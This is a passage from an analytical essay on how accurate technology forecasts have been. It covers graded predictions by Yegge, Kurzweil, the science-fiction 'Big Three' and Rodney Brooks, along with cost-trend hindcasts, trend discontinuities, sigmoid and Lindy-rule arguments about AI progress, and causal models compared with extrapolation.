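However, Yegge and Kurzweil were answering very different questions. Yegge made moderate predictions about his own industry over a few years, while Kurzweil's predictions included household robots and realistic virtual sex, and some looked twenty years ahead. Luu replies that futurists also do badly over short periods, and that Kurzweil's few hits were mostly safe bets, such as continued economic growth. That is a good reason not to excuse Kurzweil's misses on the grounds that his predictions were bold, but it doesn't show how Yegge would have done on Kurzweil's questions.

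Luu also chose Yegge because he remembered him as accurate. Luu acknowledges the risk of survivorship bias, since a forecaster picked after the fact may have been lucky rather than skilled, but argues that Yegge kept being right after Luu first noticed him. A fair sample would also include forgotten programmers who had the same inside knowledge but predicted badly. Luu does mention one famous insider who was badly wrong, Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, who said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market. Ballmer's information was as good as what Microsoft's leaders had a decade earlier, when they wrote memos about the internet that proved far-sighted.

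The economist Bryan Caplan, another of Luu's additions, had won all 23 of his settled bets. He mostly waited for people to make extreme claims, then bet against those claims. That takes good judgement, but a forecaster who works this way would rarely predict a large change before it was already likely.

Philip Tetlock also found that experts who based everything on one big idea made worse forecasts. This gives Luu some independent support, since Luu says he read Tetlock's research only after finishing nearly all of his own. But Tetlock's forecasters mostly answered questions outside their specialities, so his results support the advice to avoid a single big idea more than the claim that deep knowledge of a field makes forecasters accurate.

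### How Kurzweil can score 7 percent or 86 percent

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up 86 percent of the total.

Luu set out to check this figure but graded a different list, taken from Wikipedia, which included predictions for 2019 and some from an earlier book. These were harder, which explains part of the gap. But the two men also disagree about predictions that appear on both lists. For example, Kurzweil predicted that computers would come in the sizes of rings, pins, credit cards and books. He called this prediction essentially correct, pointing to small music players and a computer worn on the wrist. Luu marked it wrong on the grounds that only the book-sized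 computers existed.

Kurzweil also counts predictions as correct when they come true a few years late. He had predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and in 2010 he defended this by saying that IBM would have one running in 2012. By the same reasoning, he would count his 2029 forecast for a machine passing as human in conversation as essentially correct if it happened in 2033. He and Luu sometimes disagree about what it means for a technology to exist. Kurzweil treated the first translation apps for phones, released in 2009, as proof that translating telephones had arrived, whereas Luu considered the technology "basically hopeless" in 2010.

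Even the number of predictions depends on how they are counted. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that Kurzweil also counted 108 predictions in the same book, instead of 147, and considered 102 of them (94 percent) correct or essentially correct.

Volunteers with no predictions of their own to defend gave intermediate grades. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) collected their grades for the 2009 forecasts, and about 30 percent of the verdicts were plainly "true", whereas Kurzweil called 78 percent of the forecasts entirely correct. One volunteer complained that some hits were trivial. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The first claim was false and the second was true, so the pair scores 50 percent if counted as two predictions but zero if counted as one.

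A second round of volunteers graded 105 predictions for 2019, and this time the disagreement was over how to total the grades. About 12 percent of the verdicts were "true" and 52 percent "false". Luu objects that volunteers skipped questions as they liked, so these totals don't measure the share of predictions that were true. He averaged the grades for each prediction, and only 3 of the 105 came out as "true". But a single dissenter can move a prediction's average out of the top or bottom category, so averaging leaves fewer predictions at both extremes. Only 32 predictions, or 30 percent, came out as "false" by the same method. Luu's 3 percent is therefore closer to the share of predictions that nearly all the graders accepted.

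Luu's score for Yegge depends heavily on the grading rules. It rises from 4.5 out of 9 to between 7 and 8 if Yegge gets credit for being right about the general direction. Luu at least applies the same rule to everyone when he compares Yegge with the futurists, but his percentages can't be compared with those of a more lenient grader.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, came to a more favourable view of long-range forecasters in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He had commissioned the research group Arb to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of science fiction. Arb used only their non-fiction, and searched 475 files that held about a third of it. Karnofsky's main results cover predictions at least thirty years ahead. The hit rates below leave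 out ambiguous cases and near misses.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate | Hit rate on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky found Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid but harder to judge, and Heinlein's bad. He argues that if novelists writing casually could be right about half the time, people should not dismiss more careful forecasts just because they are long-range.

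The column for difficult predictions is the most relevant to trends. Arb rated difficulty from 1 to 5 and counted a prediction as difficult if it went beyond the trend of its time, was oddly detailed, or had no trend behind it. Asimov and Clarke did no worse on these than on the rest, so they were doing more than extending familiar trends. But the numbers are small, and the graders rated difficulty decades later, when knowing what had happened made it hard to judge how surprising a prediction had once been.

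The 44 and 47 percent are close to Yegge's 50, but they came from looser grading, so they are weak evidence that wide-ranging writers do as well as insiders. Luu points out that Arb marked as "unambiguously right" a passage that only asked questions about computers in professional sport, and another that said something "may well" happen. He also thinks near misses should count as misses. If every ambiguous case counts as a miss, the three rates fall to 35, 40 and 28 percent.

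Arb offered to pay readers for corrections, and some came in the comments under Karnofsky's post. In 1949, Heinlein predicted that a giant radar network and an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb first marked this correct, then changed it to ambiguous after a reader argued that it was a miss. The same reader thought Heinlein's claim that space travel was "breathing down our necks" was a fair prediction eight years before the first satellite. Arb's data collector kept it as a miss because the surrounding passage was about old people retiring to the Moon.

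Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had a language model extract and grade the predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov, using Arb's scale. Of the ten predictions he could match with Arb's, the model gave seven the same score as Arb did, and it generally graded more harshly. The number of predictions it extracted from the article varied between runs, from 12 to 17.

Karnofsky concedes that there is no benchmark for a good score. He chose the three writers by searching for the "Big Three", to avoid selecting people for their accuracy. One commenter suspected that this method still favored accurate writers, since novels whose imagined future soon looks silly are less likely to become classics.

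### An expert who forecasts obstacles

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had worked in artificial intelligence for 42 years, published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and spaceflight. He promised to review them every year until 2050. His record is better evidence than most because the wording is fixed and he can't quietly drop the failures. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concludes that the predictions held up well but were "a little too optimistic", although many readers in 2018 had thought them very pessimistic.

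Brooks bases his forecasts on what delays a technology. He estimates separately how fast research ideas, publicity, large-scale deployment and economic change move, and argues that people err by assuming all four move at the same speed. In 2018 he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of American car sales before 2027. He reports in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a follow-up from mid-2026, that their share in 2025 was below 8.5 percent. He also predicted that no robot able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would be in use before 2028. He now expects such a robot to take much longer.

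Most of Brooks's predictions have this "no earlier than" form, which makes them easier to get right. Only ten of the roughly fifty dates in his tables are for something happening *by* a given year. A delay of any length confirms a "no earlier than" forecast, so someone who answered "no earlier than 2100" for every item would have a perfect record so far. Brooks deserves more credit than that, because he was contradicting companies that had promised much earlier dates. But a correct forecast of this kind shows only that he was less wrong than they were, not how close he came. His "by" dates are riskier. He expected suborbital tourist flights to run more than once a week by 2026, and both companies in the business have paused their flights.

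Brooks grades his own forecasts, and his definitions have shifted. He doesn't consider a taxi service truly driverless if people can intervene remotely, as they do at Waymo, Google's robotaxi company. In 2026 he relaxed this rule for his forecast that driverless taxi services would not reach fifty large American cities before 2028, because he expects to be right either way. He also forecast that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Under the relaxed rule, that forecast appears to have failed already.

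Brooks also says in the scorecard that he did not foresee how much SpaceX's Falcon 9 launches would grow, though he had made no specific prediction about them. The rocket had launched 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times eight years later, a growth rate of about 38 percent a year. Looking for obstacles may lead a forecaster to overlook a technology that doesn't face any.

He also almost included a prediction of when Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew nothing about how people price it. Choosing which questions to answer is part of an expert's skill, and it raises the expert's hit rate even if their answers are no better than anyone else's. An outsider asked to forecast everything can't skip questions this way.

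Brooks and Yegge did not calculate their forecasts from a theory, so their records are evidence about expert judgement. Of the three futurists Luu scored, Kaku had the strongest training in formal theory and had interviewed more than 150 scientists for his book, but he scored lowest. He could use physics to work out that the wavelength of light limits how finely a factory can print a chip, but not to predict how long engineers would keep finding ways around that limit, or whether anyone could build a cheaper replacement by 2020.

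## How accurate are extrapolated trends, and how often do they break?

Farmer and Lafond tested trend extrapolation on price records, which allow a cleaner test than lists of predictions do. Graders can disagree about what counts as a ring-sized computer, but they have much less room to disagree about the price of a transistor in a given year. One long price record can also supply hundreds of forecasts.

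### Hindcasts of 53 technologies

Their method forecasts a product's cost from its past costs alone, without any knowledge of the technology. To imitate a forecaster in 1980, for example, they take the logarithms of the product's cost in that year and the five years before it, so that a constant percentage fall becomes a straight line. They average the five yearly changes to get a slope. They then extend that slope from the 1980 cost to every later year on record, up to twenty years ahead, and compare each forecast with the real cost. They repeat this from 1981, and so on until the record runs out. The transistor record, with 38 yearly costs, yields 450 forecasts.

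Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost as a *random walk with drift*, so each forecast starts from the latest cost. Every year the logarithm changes by the average rate μ plus a random shock, which has a permanent effect. If a shortage makes solar modules 20 percent more expensive than expected, the forecast keeps them 20 percent above the old path. Nagy and colleagues instead fitted a line through all the past points and assumed that costs would return to it. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short horizons.

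The model also implies how large the errors should be:

Ξ(τ) = ((m − 1)/(m − 3)) · (τ + τ²/m)

As before, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes. Ξ is the average squared error of the logarithmic forecast, divided by the square of K, the technology's yearly noise. This division puts milk and transistors on the same scale, so Farmer and Lafond could pool the errors of all 53 technologies.

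The term for future shocks, τ, would remain even if the forecaster knew the true slope, while the term for slope error, τ²/m, shrinks as the record gets longer. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the record, and at longer horizons the slope error is larger. The fraction at the front is needed because the forecaster must estimate K from the same few changes. It doubles the squared error when m is 5 but adds only 6 percent when m is 37.

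For transistors, μ is −0.50 and K is 0.24. The ten-year forecast is a fall of exp(5), or about 148-fold. With ten past changes, Ξ is (9/7) × (10 + 10), or 25.7. Multiplying its square root, 5.07, by 0.24 gives a typical logarithmic error of 1.22, which is a factor of 3.4 in either direction. At twenty years, the predicted fall is 22,000-fold and the typical error is a factor of about 8.

The errors of the real forecasts grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted at every horizon, far more than chance would explain. Farmer and Lafond therefore added *autocorrelation*, which means that unusually fast or slow progress in one year tends to continue into the next. A forecaster who averages a few recent changes can then easily mistake a few fast years for the long-term trend. The table applies their correction to the transistor example.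 The last column expresses the corrected logarithmic error as time by dividing it by 0.50, the yearly rate of progress.

| Years ahead | Predicted fall in cost | Typical error, simple formula | Typical error, corrected | Corrected error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12-fold | factor of 2.1 | factor of 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 148-fold | factor of 3.4 | factor of 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | factor of 8.2 | factor of 17 | 5.7 |

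The correction is partly ad hoc, because Farmer and Lafond set the autocorrelation at 0.63 to reproduce the observed errors, while the individual cost records average only about 0.27. Those records are short and the estimates poor, so 0.63 could still be right. But the higher figure may also be compensating for something the model omits, such as occasional lasting changes in the slope of a technology's cost trend. Farmer and Lafond see several such breaks in their data. They didn't model them, but the errors they measured include the effects of these breaks, and they conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting hopeless.

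### Transistors are a flattering example

Technologies that improve quickly are usually also noisy. Across the 53 technologies, the noise K is close to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement. A technology as fast as the transistor would then have a K of 0.40, and even the simple formula would give a ten-year error of a factor of 7.6 instead of 3.4. DNA sequencing improved faster still, at −0.84, and its K was 0.83.

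Solar modules improve more slowly, with a μ of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. With ten past changes, the predicted fall in cost over ten years is 2.7-fold, and the corrected typical error is also a factor of 2.7, which is equivalent to missing the date by ten years. A longer record reduces the error. Using 33 past changes, in data that ended in 2013, Farmer and Lafond forecast that modules would keep getting cheaper by about 10 percent a year, and estimated a chance of about 5 percent that they would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

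For some products, assuming no change would give better forecasts than extrapolating. Assuming no change misses the real trend, which adds μ²τ² to the squared error, where μ is the true rate of change and τ is the horizon. Extrapolating instead adds K²τ²/m, because the slope is estimated from m past changes with noise K. Under the simple formula, extrapolation is therefore more accurate only if μ is larger than K/√m, whatever the horizon. With ten past changes, transistors are well above this threshold (0.50 against 0.08), and so are solar modules (0.10 against 0.05). Aluminium is below it, because its cost fell by about 2 percent a year and its noise of 0.08 gives a threshold of 0.025.

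Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power, crude oil, gasoline, sugar, maize and gas pipelines. Dropping them probably has little effect on the estimated size of the errors, which depends mostly on noise. But it makes trends look more useful, because these are the cases where extrapolation has the least to offer over a forecast of no change. Omitting nuclear power is more serious than omitting maize, because people in the 1960s expected nuclear power to get cheaper, while nobody would have called maize a fast-improving technology.

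The remaining 53 technologies are also mostly of one kind. Farmer and Lafond class 39 of them as chemicals, a group that includes metals, and only four as computer hardware or electronics. The chemical data come largely from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they end just before the oil crisis of 1973, which raised the price of the industry's main raw material. Farmer and Lafond found that their results hold when they drop half of the technologies at random, but that check can't detect a problem that most of the records share.

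Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors shrank as they lengthened the record from 4 past changes to 16, by about as much as expected if each technology has a stable slope. If slopes changed often, older data would make forecasts worse, and short records would have done better. But at long horizons, actual progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Up to eleven years ahead this could be chance. Beyond that there is some evidence of a real slowdown, though from fewer technologies.

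### Time or production?

In 2013, Nagy and colleagues compared the forecasts of Moore's law, Wright's law and several more elaborate formulas on nearly the same data. Moore's and Wright's laws roughly tied for first. The extra detail in the other formulas didn't improve their forecasts because, as Lafond and colleagues note, fitting a second parameter to such short records often makes forecasts worse.

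Lafond and colleagues then worked out error bars for Wright's law, in the same way as Farmer and Lafond had for Moore's, and tested them on 51 products. Leaving aside autocorrelation, the average squared error is

σ² · (τ + (τ²/m) · r_f² / (r_p² + s²))

where σ is the noise in cost that production doesn't explain, r_p and r_f are the average growth rates of cumulative production in the past and over the forecast period, and s² is the variance of past growth. If production grows at one steady rate, as it roughly did in most of these industries, the last fraction is 1 and the formula turns into the one for Moore's law. The tie in the earlier contest is therefore no surprise.

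Wright's law gives more accurate forecasts when past production grew erratically, because a forecaster can see whether costs moved with production. Its forecasts are less accurate when growth later accelerates. Suppose an industry grew steadily for ten years and then doubles its growth rate for the next ten. Compared with continued steady growth, the part of the error variance that comes from estimating the slope is four times as large, and the typical logarithmic error is 58 percent larger. This is a drawback because a sudden expansion of production is the situation in which Wright's law gives a different forecast from Moore's law.

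The evidence that production drives technological progress is mixed. In 2008 Alberth found that Wright's law performed far better than a time trend, while Lafond and colleagues found little difference between the two. Lafond and colleagues also cite work by Funk and Magee on technologies that improved greatly with almost no commercial production, which is hard to explain if production experience drives progress.

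### How often does a trend jump?

Errors in cost forecasts reflect both ordinary noise and real breaks in the trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, looked directly for breaks in 38 trends, in subjects as varied as bridge spans, explosives, book prices and chess programs. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the old rate it represented, and called a jump of 10 to 100 years a moderate discontinuity and one of at least 100 years a large one.

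AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* counts 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, 39 of them large, in 20 of 38 trends. But many of these jumps occurred in records too sparse or irregular to establish the old trend with confidence. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) counts only ten events that clearly broke from a trend by a century or more, and five that clearly did so by 10 to 100 years. Thirty-two percent of the trends had a clear large break at some point.

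The clearest case is the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives per unit of weight had risen from half to twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. The other nine events include the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the intercontinental missile and an Egyptian pyramid.

On average, a trend had 0.001 clear large breaks per year. At that rate, the chance of one during a twenty-year forecast would be 2 percent. The rate for a modern technology could be higher, because some of the histories go back thousands of years and most of the breaks came after 1800. It could also be lower, because the researchers picked trends that they or others suspected of jumping. Grace treats the 32 percent as an upper bound for this reason. In a separate count, *a prior for technological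 discontinuities* reports "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author assumes, for the comparison, that a third of these would pass the stricter test, which would make the share 8 percent.

Whether an event counts as a break can depend on which curve is fitted to the earlier data. In 1858 the steamship *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any ship before it. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this. That curve also implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, but it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern*.

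Someone following the right trend could have foreseen some of the jumps. Aeroplanes were getting faster every year, but none could set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When that happened in 1919, the record speed rose fourfold at once. This jump was foreseeable from the trends in aeroplane speed and range, but not from the trend in crossing times. Grace makes the same point about missiles. In these cases, a forecaster who understood the mechanism could have known which trends to watch and extrapolated from them.

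A lasting change in slope is a bigger problem for extrapolation than a single jump. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. Only about half of the 20 trends that consistently looked linear or exponential had a discontinuity, compared with all ten that switched between the two.

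The study counts only progress that came ahead of trend, so it leaves out trends that stalled, however abruptly. Nobody built anything taller than the great pyramids for nearly four thousand years, but the data include only the jump in height when they were built. The study therefore doesn't show how often exponential growth flattens out, which is the kind of break that people most often predict for AI.

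### Every exponential ends, but when?

Growth that starts out exponential and then levels off follows an S-shaped curve, or *sigmoid*. The standard example is the logistic curve, whose growth at any moment is

y′ = k · (1 − y/L) · y

where y is the current level, k is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is almost 1 and the curve is almost a pure exponential. The early data then contain a lot of information about k and hardly any about L.

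Suppose k is 0.50 a year. The current growth rate is 0.495 if the ceiling is a hundred times today's level, and 0.4995 if it is a thousand times today's level. To tell these ceilings apart, a forecaster would have to detect a difference of less than half a percentage point in a growth rate that varies by 24 points a year, if it is as noisy as the cost of transistors.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that better data wouldn't necessarily help forecasters estimate the ceiling on growth. Growth may not slow as smoothly as the logistic equation assumes. Some processes may grow exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and only then begin to slow. Before that point, curves with very different ceilings are identical, so even infinitely many perfect measurements could not tell them apart. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to such data will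 get an estimate of the ceiling, but that estimate comes from the choice of equation.

Such fits tend to err in the same direction, placing the turning point too early. In a simulated epidemic, the estimated turning point stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real turning point arrived. Real forecasts show a similar pattern. A peer-reviewed paper of July 2020 fitted a sophisticated sigmoid to COVID-19 cases and predicted a total of 14 million infections worldwide; by September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Forecasters have announced an imminent peak many times since, but production kept rising. They were right that the Earth contains a finite amount of oil, but that wasn't enough to predict when production would peak.

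Theory can help if it supplies the ceiling, L. An epidemic, for example, can't infect more than the whole population, so L is known and doesn't have to be estimated from the data. Even then, the timing remains uncertain, because two curves can match up to their midpoint and share a ceiling but approach it at very different speeds.

Scott Alexander applied this line of thought to AI in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He was answering people who dismiss forecasts of very capable AI by saying that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. Alexander agrees that they do, but denies that this helps predict the next few years. His examples are forecasters who kept predicting that a trend was about to flatten when it wasn't: United Nations demographers on falling birth rates, energy analysts on solar power, and a team that fitted curves to the length of tasks AI can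 complete. These hand-picked failures show that the mistake is common, but one could fill a similar list with exponentials that people extended too far.

Alexander says the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand the process behind it. The airspeed record, for instance, rose through several generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits. A good engineer could have estimated the last generation's limit of about 3,500 kilometres per hour, and a good economist could have foreseen that no country would pay for a successor. For people who reject all such models of AI, he proposes a default called *Lindy's law*, by which a process will last about as long as it already has. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so the default is another seven years, with a 22 percent chance that the trend ends within two. He thinks anyone who expects it to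 end sooner should explain why.

### What does a trend's age show?

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, explains where such a rule could come from. If a process has the same unknown chance of ending every year, and all values from zero up to some maximum seem equally likely, then each year it survives is evidence against the high values. After a while, the chance that something of age t₀ will reach age t is t₀/t. A seven-year-old trend then has a 7/9 chance of reaching nine years, which leaves Alexander's 22 percent chance that it ends sooner. The observer's estimate of the yearly risk falls as the process ages, even though the risk itself stays constant.

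Under this formula, the trend's median remaining life is seven years. Alexander also says that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but the average under t₀/t is infinite because of the small chance that a trend lasts enormously long. Ord shows that a rule can make either the median or the average remaining life equal to the current age, but not both. If the average is to be seven years, the chance of survival is (t₀/t)², and the chance that the trend ends within two years rises from 22 percent to 40. The starting date matters less, since counting from 2017 instead of 2019 lowers the 22 percent to 18.

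A more serious objection is that forecasts from such a rule are usually right but so wide that they seldom help anyone plan. The astrophysicist Richard Gott derived a similar rule by assuming that an observer arrives at a random moment in a thing's life, which gives a 95 percent chance that its remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times its age. Gott tested this on the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his 1993 paper appeared, and all 42 that had closed by 2016 fell within the range. But for a seven-year-old trend, the range runs from about two months to 273 years.

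Ord shows that the rule's median guess is balanced even where it is absurd. If someone guessed, once in every year of each person's life, that the person's remaining years would equal their age, half of the guesses would be too low and half too high. But nearly all the guesses for children would be too low, and nearly all those for eighty-year-olds too high. The errors cancel only across all ages, which does not help a forecaster who already knows the age. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, criticizes Gott's rule for this reason and concludes that nothing justifies using it indiscriminately to predict how long a thing of known age will last.

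Under Ord's mathematics, the rule fails if the yearly chance of ending rises exponentially, as it does for adult humans. Greater age then means less time left. A trend that depends on exponentially growing inputs may be of this type. Suppose an industry takes 0.1 percent of the world economy and triples its spending every year. It would need the whole economy in a little over six years, whether the tripling began two years ago or twenty, and each further year of growth would leave less time before that limit. This is the best reply to Alexander's default, although Ord wrote three years earlier and on a different subject.

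A critic who uses this reply has to say which input will run out and roughly when, which is the kind of model Alexander asks for, so the slogan about sigmoids is still not enough. But the reply weakens his claim that people without such a model should start from Lindy's law. Ord notes that the argument behind the law depends on knowing nothing at all, and even a sceptic about AI models knows that data centres cost money. The hindcasts are a better default for such a sceptic, because they record how measured trends in other technologies behaved. They suggest that a steady trend usually continues for about a decade, with forecast errors that grow quickly and perhaps a slight slowdown towards the end. However, the hindcasts concern costs, mostly those of chemicals.

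Runchey makes a different complaint in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, that trend forecasters never say what would prove them wrong. METR fits an exponential to AI's time horizon, and if the doubling time changes, METR can adjust it and keep the exponential. Runchey prefers a model that the physicist Didier Sornette developed for financial bubbles. It predicts a period in which growth must break down, so the model is wrong if growth doesn't break down then. But it has seven parameters, and Runchey concedes that the record of AI time horizons is too short to estimate them.

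Trend extrapolation can meet his demand without a new curve if it comes with error bars. In the transistor example, with ten past changes and Farmer and Lafond's correction, the 95 percent range for a ten-year forecast runs from a 6-fold to a 3,700-fold fall in cost. A result outside that range would count against the trend. But the test isn't sensitive, because progress could slow from 39 percent a year to 16 percent for the whole decade before the result fell outside the range.

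## Have causal models beaten extrapolation on the same quantities?

Alexander's advice to understand the process behind a trend helps a forecaster only if causal models predict better than extrapolating the trend. Testing this requires forecasting the same quantity over the same years both ways. An early test, on American air travel, strongly favoured causal models.

Armstrong and Grohman (1972), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Long-Range Market Forecasting*, compared three sets of forecasts of the miles that paying passengers would fly within the United States from 1963 to 1968. The trend forecast extended the average growth rate of the previous ten years. The causal model was an equation linking miles flown per person to fares, flight speed, income and safety, updated with data for 1938 to 1962. The third set came from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose staff apparently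 started from past trends and adjusted them by judgement for expected changes in the economy, population and fares. On average the causal model missed by 5.8 percent, the trend by 19.3 percent and the FAA by 28.1 percent.

The test provides less evidence than its 21 forecasts per method suggest. Armstrong and Grohman made six forecasts with each method from 1962, five from 1963 and so on. They calculated that the causal model's lead would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times, but this treats the forecasts as independent, when all of them cover the same six years in one market. Air travel boomed in those years and the trend and FAA forecasts were nearly always too low, so almost any method that predicted faster growth would have beaten them. The forecasts also reached less than three years ahead on average, which is short for a study of long-range forecasting.

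The causal model's advantage must have come from its coefficients, not from better forecasts of fares and incomes. Armstrong and Grohman extended these drivers at their average growth rates over the previous ten years, just as the trend forecast did for air travel. If their equation relating growth in travel to growth in the drivers had fitted the previous decade well, putting in that decade's growth in fares and incomes would have given roughly that decade's growth in travel, and the two forecasts would have nearly agreed. Instead the model's forecasts were much higher. Armstrong and Grohman settled on some of the coefficients by judgement and trial and error, after the boom had happened. They acknowledge that these were not advance forecasts in the strictest sense, but they doubt that later knowledge affected the forecasts much, because they were not experts on air travel.

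The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated the airlines, provides better evidence. It had developed its equations independently, and the forecasts it made in 1959 for 1960 to 1965 beat a trend line. However, they cover the same market and part of the same boom.

Armstrong and Grohman also proposed that causal methods have a larger advantage when conditions change a lot. One reason to expect this is that an equation that includes fares can account for a collapse in fares, while a trend line can't. They used the length of the forecast as a stand-in for the amount of change, rather than comparing calm periods with turbulent ones, and found that the causal model's lead widened as the forecasts got longer. But a trend forecast whose growth rate is too low falls further behind every year, so the lead would have widened even if growth had settled at a new steady rate in 1963. The ratio between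 the two errors also tended to rise, but random noise can hide a steady bias more easily in a one-year forecast than in a six-year one, and there was only one six-year forecast.

The econometrician Herman Wold had suggested the opposite, that causal methods do worse relative to extrapolation when conditions change. Armstrong and Grohman reviewed an earlier study of American output that gave his view some support. Wold could be right if an upheaval also changes how people respond to fares and incomes, since the coefficients describe the old responses. Reviews of forecasting studies in the 1970s, including one by Armstrong, supported only the weaker conclusion that causal methods are not necessarily more accurate than extrapolation.

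### Experts against cost curves

Tests of technology cost forecasts have more often compared trend curves with people's forecasts than with causal models. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) covers six energy technologies for which the researchers had both expert estimates and observed costs. They used Moore's law and Wright's law to make forecasts from various past years, then compared these and the experts' forecasts with actual costs in 2019. The curves' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The curves' median forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, which includes comments from the researchers.

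Six technologies are too few to settle which approach is better. If the two were equally good, the curves would still win at least five of six comparisons about 11 percent of the time. The six are also not fully independent, because the same climate policies affect many of them. No forecast reached more than ten years ahead, and Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that curves beat experts in most cases.

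An *expert elicitation*, in which researchers ask specialists for a range of future costs, is a form of expert judgement, not a causal model, and the questions can steer the answers. Gambhir, Green and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?*, observe that in most elicitations researchers asked how costs would respond to research funding and left out the effect of building more of the technology. The study by Meng and colleagues therefore suggests that specialists' estimates were less accurate than forecasts based on the cost record alone, but it doesn't show how accurate an explicit causal model would have been.

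Both the curves and the experts underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because policies and market changes across the energy sector sped up progress. A causal model with policy as a driver could have captured this in principle, but only if its users had foreseen the policies.

*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that wind power costs fell far more in five years than experts had predicted in 2015. In a repeat survey in 2020, the experts' cost forecasts for 2050 were 50 percent below those from 2015. According to Gambhir and colleagues, the survey's researchers suspect that the experts underestimated how much competitive auctions would push down prices.

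### Solar power in energy-economy models

Energy-economy models are closer to what people usually mean by a theory-backed forecast. An *integrated assessment model* links equations for the economy, the energy system and the climate, and typically computes the cheapest mix of technologies that meets a climate target. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) relies on such models in its reports, but the models have a poor record on solar power.

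*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examines 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the investment cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6 percent a year, and all were below 6 percent. The actual fall was 15 percent a year. Over ten years, the average projection implies a 23 percent fall, but costs fell by about 80 percent, so the projected cost for 2020 was almost four times the actual cost. The International Energy Agency's projections of the cost of solar electricity were also much too high, even in its scenarios with the strongest climate policies and the fastest innovation.

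A simple trend would also have been wrong, but by less. Extrapolating Farmer and Lafond's rate for solar modules would have given a forecast a little under twice the true cost. This comparison is rough because a module is only part of a solar power system and their data ran to 2013.

Many of the models that did so badly include Wright's law. In these models, a fall in the price of solar panels leads to more construction, which makes panels cheaper again. Many models also assume perfect foresight, so the cheapest solution can be to build solar power faster than any real industry could. Modellers therefore capped solar power's growth and set *floor costs*, below which its price could never fall. They had little evidence for the values they chose. Way and colleagues show that actual costs have repeatedly fallen below these floors.

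These limits all bias projections towards solar power that is expensive and scarce, so their errors can't cancel out. They can also reinforce each other. If a limit on growth slows construction in the model, the industry gains less experience, panels stay expensive, and even fewer get built. Way and colleagues consider the limits a likely and important reason for the misses, but confirming this would require rerunning the old models without them.

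The solar comparison was therefore not a clean test of theory against trend, because both sides used Wright's law and the less accurate side added assumptions that turned out to be wrong. It was also uneven, because Way and colleagues used the actual later deployment in their hindcasts, whereas deployment in the energy-economy models was itself projected. The modellers also call their results projections, not forecasts, since each depends on a stated policy. However, Way and colleagues cite a forecast published in 2010 that used Wright's law. Its estimate of 2020 solar costs was far more accurate than any projection from the energy-economy models or the agency at the time.

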